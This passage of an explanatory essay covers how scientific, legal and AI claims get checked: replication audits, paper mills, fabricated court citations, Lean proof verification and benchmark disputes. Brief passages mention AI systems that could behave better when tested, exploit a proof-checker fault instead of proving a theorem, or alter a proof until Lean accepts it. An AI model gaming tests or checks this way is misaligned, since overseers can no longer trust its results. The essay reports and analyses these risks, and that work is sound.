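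A verifier can also repeat the study with new data, which is called a replication. This tests the claim itself, but a failed replication doesn't show whether the original result came from chance, a poor method or fraud. Published studies tend to overstate the effects they find, so a good replication needs more participants than the original. If the original finding was only just statistically significant, a replication needs about ten times as many participants to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026, *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*).

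Laboratory work costs even more. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* reports that the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative received about $275,000 to repeat 60 to 100 experiments, each in at least three laboratories. That is at most about $1,500 per repetition, which probably didn't cover the scientists' time.

Finally, a verifier can look for traces of fabrication. In 2018 Jana Christopher, of the scientific publisher FEBS Press, warned about sets of submitted papers with suspicious Western blots, pictures in which dark bands show that a sample contains particular proteins. According to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, unrelated experiments appeared on identical backgrounds, as if somebody had pasted different bands onto the same empty picture. Other traces include odd synonyms left by software that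 disguises copied text, and references to papers that don't exist. Such evidence can damage an author far more than a failed replication, but a careful forger may leave no traces.

### What the audits found

In the best-known audit, published in 2015, a large group of researchers called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Of the 97 that had reported a statistically significant result, only 36 percent produced one in the same direction the second time. Holzmeister and colleagues think this may understate the share of genuine effects, because many of the replications had too few participants. A later project on cancer biology did little better, with fewer than half of its 50 experiments holding up, according to The New York Times (2026).

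The largest audit so far is SCORE, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes their replications of 164 studies published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Nearly all the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the size originally reported.

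About 49 percent of the papers replicated, counting a significant result in the same direction as the original as success. About 10 percent produced a significant result that contradicted the original pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent across the 13 definitions of success that the researchers tried.

SCORE also checked whether papers' data would reproduce their published numbers. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and asked the authors for any they couldn't find. They obtained the authors' data for only 24 percent, and for some others they could rebuild the data from the original sources. They assessed 143 papers in all and got exactly the published numbers for 54 percent. For about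 74 percent they came at least close, which for most figures meant within 15 percent.

Much of the difference came from what the authors had shared. When analysts had both the data and the code, they got results at least close to the published ones for about 88 percent of papers. When they had to rebuild the data themselves, the figure was about 38 percent. Miske and colleagues point out that such a failure doesn't prove the finding wrong, since the analyst may have made a mistake or misread a vague description.

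The Institute for Replication tested a more favourable sample of 110 recent articles from 12 leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. Its teams reproduced the published results about 85 percent of the time. When they reanalysed the same data using other reasonable methods, 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience found more results that didn't hold up, so the true rate may be lower. In the detection formula, experience raises d, the chance that a check succeeds.

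The Brazilian initiative published its results in 2025. Its laboratories completed valid repetitions of 47 experiments. Between 15 and 45 percent of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria they used.

### How much published work anyone checks

These audits cover a tiny part of published science. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, count 5.6 million articles published in 2020. PubPeer is a website where scientists comment on published papers, mostly to report possible problems. By February 2024, its users had commented on 105,325 articles. Ten years of publishing at the 2020 rate would produce 56 million articles, of which fewer than one in 500 would have received a comment. The rate is higher at the journal PLOS ONE, whose records are unusually easy to search. Of its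 276,956 articles, 0.8 percent have received comments.

Replications are rarer. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) uses a database of just over 1,000 replications from many fields, which would be about one for every 50,000 articles published in the same ten years. This is only a rough indication of how rare published replications are, because the database is incomplete and many articles contain nothing that anyone could repeat.

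Scientists also run checks they never publish. A laboratory that tries to build on a result and fails may drop the idea. This is a form of withdrawal, and other scientists get no warning from it. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid calling their work a replication because they think the label will make it harder to publish.

The risk of being caught also varies, because famous results attract more attention than obscure ones. A scientist who fakes an obscure paper may reasonably put the chance of exposure at 1 percent. By the deterrence condition given earlier, the loss from exposure would then have to be more than 99 times the gain from the paper.

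### Failures without fakers

Many findings can fail to replicate even if every scientist is honest. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their studies are small and detect a true effect only 40 percent of the time, which gives 40 correct findings. The usual threshold for significance lets through 5 percent of the 900 false ideas, which gives another 45 findings. If journals publish only significant results, readers see these 85 findings. Perfect replications would confirm only the 40 correct ones, or 47 percent, which is about the rate that SCORE found.

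A researcher may report selectively, trying several analyses and publishing the one with the clearest result. She may do this knowingly or sincerely believe she has found the right analysis. Honest researchers can also get different answers because they use different methods, and a replication can fail because it missed a real effect.

The threat of exposure can't deter most of these failures, because an honest researcher isn't trying to deceive anyone. Fear might make her check her code more carefully or discourage her from knowingly reporting results selectively, but it won't give her more participants or make her hypothesis true.

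Honest failures also make fakers harder to identify. Suppose that 2 percent of papers rest on invented data and all of those fail to replicate, while half of the other 98 percent fail too. A failed replication then raises the chance that a given paper is fabricated from 2 percent to only about 4 percent. Colleagues would be wrong to suspect every researcher whose study fails, but if they treat them all leniently, fakers benefit too.

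### What a failed replication costs its author

The mildest penalty is that other scientists stop relying on the paper and cite it less. Universities count citations when they decide on promotions, so losing them could hurt a scientist's career. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals Nature and Science. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public.

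Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read a sample of later papers that cited the failed ones. Only 12 percent mentioned that the result had failed to replicate, so a reader who came across the claim in one of these papers usually wouldn't learn that it had failed.

Experts had not been fooled to the same extent. Before the replications, researchers bet on the outcomes, and the market prices predicted well which studies would fail. The papers they trusted least were cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but their data can't show this.

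Other studies disagree about whether a failed replication reduces a paper's citations. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* looked at 95 of the Open Science Collaboration's replications and found little evidence of any change. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14 percent over 14 years. The decline grew with time, so studies that stop after a few years could miss much of it.

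Even the larger estimated loss, 14 percent of citations, is a weak deterrent. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. A paper would need about 114 citations a year for a 14 percent loss to cancel that advantage. Their result doesn't mean that being false attracts citations, but a scientist who invents a surprising finding can expect more attention than one who reports a dull one, and an ordinary failed replication takes away only part of that attention.

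### Retractions and paper mills

A journal can impose a heavier penalty by retracting a paper, which means declaring publicly that nobody should rely on it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that scientists cite papers much less after a retraction. But journals are slow to retract. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* studied 2,047 retracted articles and found that retraction came, on average, about 33 months after publication. By then the author may already have used the paper to get a job or a grant.

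This delay matters most for paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced or invented research papers. Many customers need a publication to get promoted and have little interest in research. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7 percent said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them, or written papers for others. If a doctor keeps her promotion when a journal retracts the paper, the retraction does her very little harm. The mill has already been paid, and its owners' names aren't on the paper.

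Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. They estimate that the number of such papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature doubles every 15 years. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon'* (2025) reports that suspected mill papers have been doubling more than twice as fast as retractions and PubPeer comments. If this continued for six years, the number of new suspected mill papers would grow sixteenfold, while the number of retractions would grow less than fourfold.

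In data up to 2020, journals had retracted 28.7 percent of the suspected paper-mill papers. Richardson and colleagues project that only about a quarter will ever be retracted. Somebody had already identified these papers as suspicious, so the share retracted among all mill papers must be lower.

The people who should have checked papers sometimes contributed to the problem. At PLOS ONE, Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors, many of them because an unusually high number of the papers they accepted were later retracted or criticised. These editors handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30.2 percent of those it retracted. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted. Richardson and colleagues could find this pattern because the journal disclosed which editor handled each paper. Most journals don't, so corrupt editors elsewhere face less risk of being caught.

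Punishing journals has not stopped the trade either. The Academic Research and Development Association, a broker, advertised journals in which it could guarantee publication. Scopus, a large index of scientific journals, removed a third of them, compared with 0.5 percent of other journals. New journals then appeared on the broker's list. Removal can ruin a journal, but the broker only has to spend time finding another.

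### Data Colada and Francesca Gino

Exposure can do much more harm to a prominent scientist. Three behavioural scientists, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, examine published research in their spare time on their blog, Data Colada. In 2021 they gave Harvard Business School evidence that someone had tampered with data in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a well-known professor there who studied dishonesty.

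One paper reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. The spreadsheet behind one of its experiments was sorted by group and participant number, except for a few out-of-place rows that strongly supported the paper's conclusion. Excel files keep a hidden record of the order in which the program calculates formulas, and that record suggested that somebody had moved these rows from one experimental group to the other. Rerunning the published analysis on the altered data would not have revealed this.

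Harvard investigated, concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and placed her on unpaid leave in June 2023. Data Colada then published its evidence in four posts. In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure, a penalty it had not imposed for decades. Gino denies falsifying data.

A few volunteers set off a process that ended an eminent scientist's career at Harvard. The case may have deterred some other scientists, although nobody has measured this. But the earliest of the four papers dated from 2012, so its authors had benefited from it for about nine years before Harvard received the complaint.

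The volunteers also risked financial ruin. In August 2023 Gino sued them and Harvard for at least $25 million, alleging defamation among other things. Other scientists raised more than $300,000 for the volunteers' defence. A federal judge dismissed the claims against them in September 2024, more than a year after the suit began.

Zoé Ziani had raised doubts about Gino's work earlier, as a doctoral student without the secure jobs and famous friends that Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons had. By her account, members of her committee would not approve her dissertation until she removed the criticism.

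Burdens like these worsen the volunteer's dilemma because they fall on the verifier alone. *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* says that public exposure deters fraud, but that many researchers hesitate to report misconduct because they fear retaliation. It calls for stronger deterrents than retraction, including criminal charges and the loss of medical licences. Harsher penalties would give fakers more to lose, but they would also give accused scientists more reason to fight their accusers in court.

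### Checks that every paper must pass

Some journals now require authors to hand over their data and code, and a data editor runs the code before the paper appears, rather than relying on volunteers to check the arithmetic. The check applies to every paper with data the journal can use, so nobody can leave it to someone else. It also works without a severe penalty, because an author whose code gives the wrong number has to correct it before publication, whether the mistake was honest or not.

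Some before-and-after evidence suggests such rules change what authors do. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* followed its 12 journals from 2014 to 2023. The share of papers with a data or code package rose from 59 percent to about 90 percent. In journals that appointed a data editor during that time, much of the improvement came within the first year. This timing suggests the rule mattered, though attitudes to sharing were changing everywhere.

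Miske and colleagues could get the data for 16 percent of papers in journals that required neither data sharing nor checks, 87.5 percent in journals that required sharing, and 100 percent in journals that also ran their own checks. Among the papers they could test, they got exactly the published numbers for 40 percent in journals with no such rules and 65 to 72 percent in the others. This doesn't prove that the rules caused the difference, because most of the journals with rules were in economics and political science, where habits also differ.

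Compulsory checks are still unusual, but they are spreading. Of the 62 journals in the SCORE sample, 3.2 percent ran their own checks in 2018 and 19.4 percent did by mid-2025. Checking may also become cheaper. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) describe an AI-assisted system that retrieves a paper's data and code, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. They sampled 384 political science studies to use it on.

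In preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can see if they later switched to an analysis with a better result. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. The researcher then gains nothing in that journal by producing a positive result, which reduces the temptation to fake one or to report selectively.

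In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register trials and name that measure in advance, only 2 did. Other things had changed too, including the standard of ordinary care, which may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. But the size of the drop suggests that many earlier successes depended on researchers being free to choose what to report.

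Preregistration still depends on someone comparing the plan with the published paper. Holzmeister and colleagues stress that a plan helps only if it is detailed and the researchers follow it. Neither preregistration nor a requirement to submit code does much to stop someone determined to fake results, who can register a sensible plan, invent data that fit it and submit code that runs. To catch this, a journal would have to check how the data were produced, for example by getting them directly from the laboratory's instruments or the company that ran the survey.

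## Checking what AI systems write

One check of a shared object can serve everybody who relies on it. A journal that reruns an author's code protects everyone who reads the paper. Checking a published proof works the same way, as does checking an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), as long as every user gets the same version. But a chatbot's answer to a private question usually has only one reader. If somebody else asks a similar question and discovers a mistake, the first reader never hears about it, and any mistake in her own answer may be different.

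AI output can also be false without anybody intending to deceive. A language model writes text that is likely to follow from what came before, and sometimes it cites a court case or a scientific paper that doesn't exist. Engineers call these hallucinations. The model has no reputation or income to lose, so deterrence can work only on people, such as the developer who sells the model or a user who presents its text as their own.

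### Answers with one reader

AI assistants often list sources beside an answer, so checking may take only a click, but few people click. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). They clicked on a link in Google's AI-written summary on 1 percent of visits when one appeared.

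If everyone who opens a source is checking the answer, and half of them notice when it is wrong, then r is 0.01, d is 0.5 and N is 1 in the detection formula, and the reader catches a mistake 0.5 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because many people who click only want to read more. But some readers spot a mistake without clicking, and many searches are too trivial to be worth checking.

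Weikuan Gu points out that people who read only an AI's answer won't see that a journal has withdrawn the paper behind it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes how he and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test was small and used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

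### Measuring a model by sampling its answers

All these private answers come from a small number of models, so anyone can put many questions to a model and count the mistakes. The count can show how often the model gets things wrong, but not whether it gave a particular user a wrong answer. A developer may lose customers after a bad result. If the developer then improves the model, people who never check anything get better answers too.

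In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The sourcing was seriously flawed in 31 percent, for example because a source was missing or didn't support the claim, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies.

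If the 3,000 answers were a random sample, the 45 percent figure would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the answers were to the same questions. The BBC found some improvement since a test it had run a few months earlier. Developers have since released several new generations of models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how accurate the assistants are now.

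UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they look up documents before answering.

Sampling is good at finding common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and someone still has to recognise that it is dangerous. A tester's questions may also differ from those of ordinary users, who bring long conversations, personal details and leading questions. And a model that can detect a test could behave better for testers than for users, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less pollution in emissions tests than on the road.

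### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a better test of deterrence because someone has to sign them, the other side gets a copy and has good reason to look for mistakes, and the judge can impose a penalty. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

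A legal brief may have only two careful readers, the opposing lawyer and the judge, but they are much more likely to check it than someone scrolling past a video. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of checking the citations and, when checking, a 90 percent chance of noticing an invented case. If they work independently, at least one will catch it about 96 percent of the time. If one video viewer in a thousand checked and half of those checks succeeded, a video would need about 6,600 viewers to have the same chance of a fabrication being caught.

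Verifiers don't always work independently. ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* describes a Minneapolis case, Nuvola v. Wright, in which a lawyer left the checking of his opponent's citations to others, even though he had a direct interest in finding mistakes. Some of the cited cases turned out not to exist. The court called his failure to check "troubling" and objected to being left as the final check, but it didn't penalise him because he had cited no fake cases himself.

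Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It collects court decisions from around the world in cases where generative AI produced invented material, mostly fake citations. eDiscovery Today (2025) counted 149 cases in it that June. By 23 November 2026 there were 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

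Charlotin's count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 for the fourth quarter when it was a little more than half over, though he may still find more. By contrast, Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses Charlotin's data but includes only American decisions that involve a lawyer, shows an increase from year to year. It lists 14 decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to about 10 October, more than twice the previous year's pace.

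The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, so none of these figures is an error rate. If opponents checked filings more carefully, the count would rise even if the filings were getting better. The number of filings written with AI has also grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of law students working as summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, there aren't that many cases. He attributes most of the recent decline to better AI models and tools.

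### Mistakes the filer never noticed

If a lawyer knowingly invents a case, the opponent can look it up within minutes, and the penalty for being caught can far outweigh the benefit of one extra citation. The deterrence condition therefore implies that almost nobody should do it. Most of the people who filed the thousands of fake citations probably thought they were real.

Individual cases support this. Lawyers for the insurance company State Farm admitted that eight court filings had cited nonexistent authorities. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who had used the AI tool said she believed it was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations itself. She was not a faker in the sense used here, and no penalty would have deterred her from citing authorities she didn't know were fake.

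Penalties can still make people more careful. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner argues that a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to skip the citation check again, especially since no insurance covers reputational damage. That is plausible for the sanctioned lawyer, but it is less clear that other lawyers learn from the penalty, and some legal scholars think courts punish these mistakes too inconsistently to deter others. American courts imposed about $145,000 in such penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery.

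Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who found that people representing themselves accounted for most American cases. They have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of the problem. Many use a free chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer. A free tool that looks up each citation in court records, such as those of the Free Law Project, would probably help them more than a larger fine.

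Some filers submitted false material even after being told about the problem. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the fabricated citations came after the problem had been pointed out. In the Delaware case Leiske v. Kidd, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

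Legalytics, a newsletter that reviewed 100 recent cases from Charlotin's database, suggests that lawyers who honestly correct a mistake after it is discovered may get a warning, while those who deflect blame can be fined or suspended. This gives lawyers a reason to admit a mistake once someone has caught it, but it doesn't help with mistakes that both sides missed.

Invented references also turn up in research papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Several reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it, but a reviewer, unlike an opposing lawyer, gains nothing by finding a fake reference.

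### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

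The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. A careless translation might call a, b and c "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

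Lean will accept this as a properly written statement, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake will be noticed. It is worse if the translation accidentally makes a theorem easier, because the kernel will correctly accept a proof of the easier statement, and a reader may think the original has been proved.

People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This can be quick if the definitions are in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts have checked, but otherwise it can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of mathematical structure. The definitions its statement needs are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. When Xena published its post, the writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the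 definitions of the sporadic groups, which are exceptions to the general pattern. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every zero apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on lies on the line where the real part is one half.

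The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified that it was correct. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
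3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs could handle every item except the first, which needed human mathematical judgement about a definition a few lines long and the parts of Mathlib it uses.

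Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the exported proof with its digest in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so that anyone can confirm they are checking the same file. He also confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that test, an author could assume the conclusion as an extra axiom and "prove" it in one step. One checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the proof, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one feature of the proof.

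This is close to the ideal case for relying on a few verifiers. Everyone gets the same proof, a check gives a definite answer, and a sceptic can repeat it in minutes without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland. The problem was also famous enough that people were sure to check at once.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Less famous results get less attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction.

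About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. That fits the idea that formal checking catches such slips, though three papers are too few to prove much. Three in 722 is not the error rate either, because people had hardly begun to read the other manuscripts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

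A paper can come with Lean code even if Lean hasn't checked its main result. Xena looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with code and found that in around 38, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that Lean checked the main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" on a list of results could easily assume that it did.

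The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. An AI system asked to translate a proof can change it until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but the Lean proof is no evidence that the written argument works. That matters to mathematicians, who read proofs mainly to learn from them.

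### When several checkers fail together

The kernel is also software and can have faults. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz guessed that if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker.

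de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how both could fail. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, attributes it to two unrelated faults, which Kiran Gopinathan and Jeremy Chen had reported. The kernel neglected to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had a different fault. The false proof exploited both, because the expression that the kernel never inspected was one that this version of nanoda accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their fault about a week before anyone reported the kernel's. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

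Paulson (2026), who has worked on rival proof software for decades, was sceptical of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the kernel had let through. Some evidence against him appeared two days later. An OpenAI AI system that specialises in security had searched Lean's kernel and found several more faults, and de Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These faults came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that anyone relied on, but they do suggest that a second, separately built checker is worth having.

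*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors in it, so Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same faults.

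Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, mentions another worry behind this work, that an AI system told to prove a theorem might instead exploit a fault in the kernel if that is easier. He has not yet seen a system attempt this unless somebody had asked it to.

### AI systems as verifiers

Lean used to be practical mainly for people willing to spend months translating a proof into code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. AI systems have made checking easier in other fields too, including the audits of open-source code and the notes on X described earlier. When a check takes almost no effort or money, a user could have a second model check every private answer, which would raise r from about 1 percent to 100 percent.

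The value of such a check depends on d, and the second model may share the first one's weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

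*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem, in which models grading other models gave higher scores to those that resembled them. Both studies used models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but developers still train their models on much of the same text.

Models that share a weakness add little to each other's checks, like the ten verifiers in the earlier example who all used one detection program. If three models each miss 20 percent of mistakes and fail independently, all three miss the same mistake less than 1 percent of the time. But if all three miss the same 15 of every 100 mistakes, perhaps because those false claims appear all over the internet, together they still miss about 15 percent.

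An AI writer and an AI checker can avoid this problem when something outside both of them determines whether the work is correct. Sutherland used Claude to run his checks on a proof that Claude had helped to write, but this did no harm, because Lean's checkers decided whether the proof passed. A search of court records can likewise establish that a case exists without relying on what any model learned in training. It can't settle a dispute like the one in Leiske v. Kidd, which involved false descriptions of real cases. A second model could compare the judgments with the brief, but if it misreads a passage in the same way as the first, both will miss the false description.

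## Checking what AI companies say

A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but the developer's claims about its model are often harder to check. How hard depends on the claim. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can repeat a public test and compare the score with the company's. Customers can run statistical tests on a provider's answers to see whether they come from the advertised model. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report it promised. But when a company says that an unreleased model is safe, or that nothing went wrong during testing, only people it gives access to can check.

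### Scores on public tests

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test built by Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI ran the test itself and measured a score of about 10 percent. Crouse reports a ranking in *OpenAI's o3* in which o3 came third, behind two other OpenAI models.

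The gap doesn't show that OpenAI lied. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better tools, and the two tests used different selections of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. But most people remembered the 25 percent, and a customer who bought access to o3 in April had no obvious way to get that performance from it.

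Epoch AI was not a complete outsider either. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it says that OpenAI commissioned and paid for the test's 300 core problems, and admits that it had not communicated this clearly enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced its score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems private to allow independent testing.

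OpenAI's money did not stop Epoch AI from publishing a result that embarrassed OpenAI. Still, the case shows how few people can check some scores on well-known tests. Anyone could buy access to o3, but hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI had the test questions. If questions are public, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores lose their meaning. Keeping the questions secret reduces that risk, but then only whoever holds them can repeat the test.

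In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had earned that place with a different version, tuned to please people in conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". Readers couldn't tell from that label that the released model might do worse.

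LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the special version's answers in them as longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the released version to its ranking and tightened its rules, saying that Meta's reading of the old ones "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version came 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

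Meta had given the voters one model and everyone else another, the kind of split view that transparency logs are meant to prevent. LMArena could expose this quickly because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run the exact model the public had received. When a developer keeps the weights on its own computers, outsiders can only check indirectly whether they are all using the same model.

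### Which model is answering

Most businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send questions to a provider's computers and get answers back. They pay for a named model but can't see which one is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model or a quantized copy of the right one. A quantized copy stores the weights less precisely and needs less computing power.

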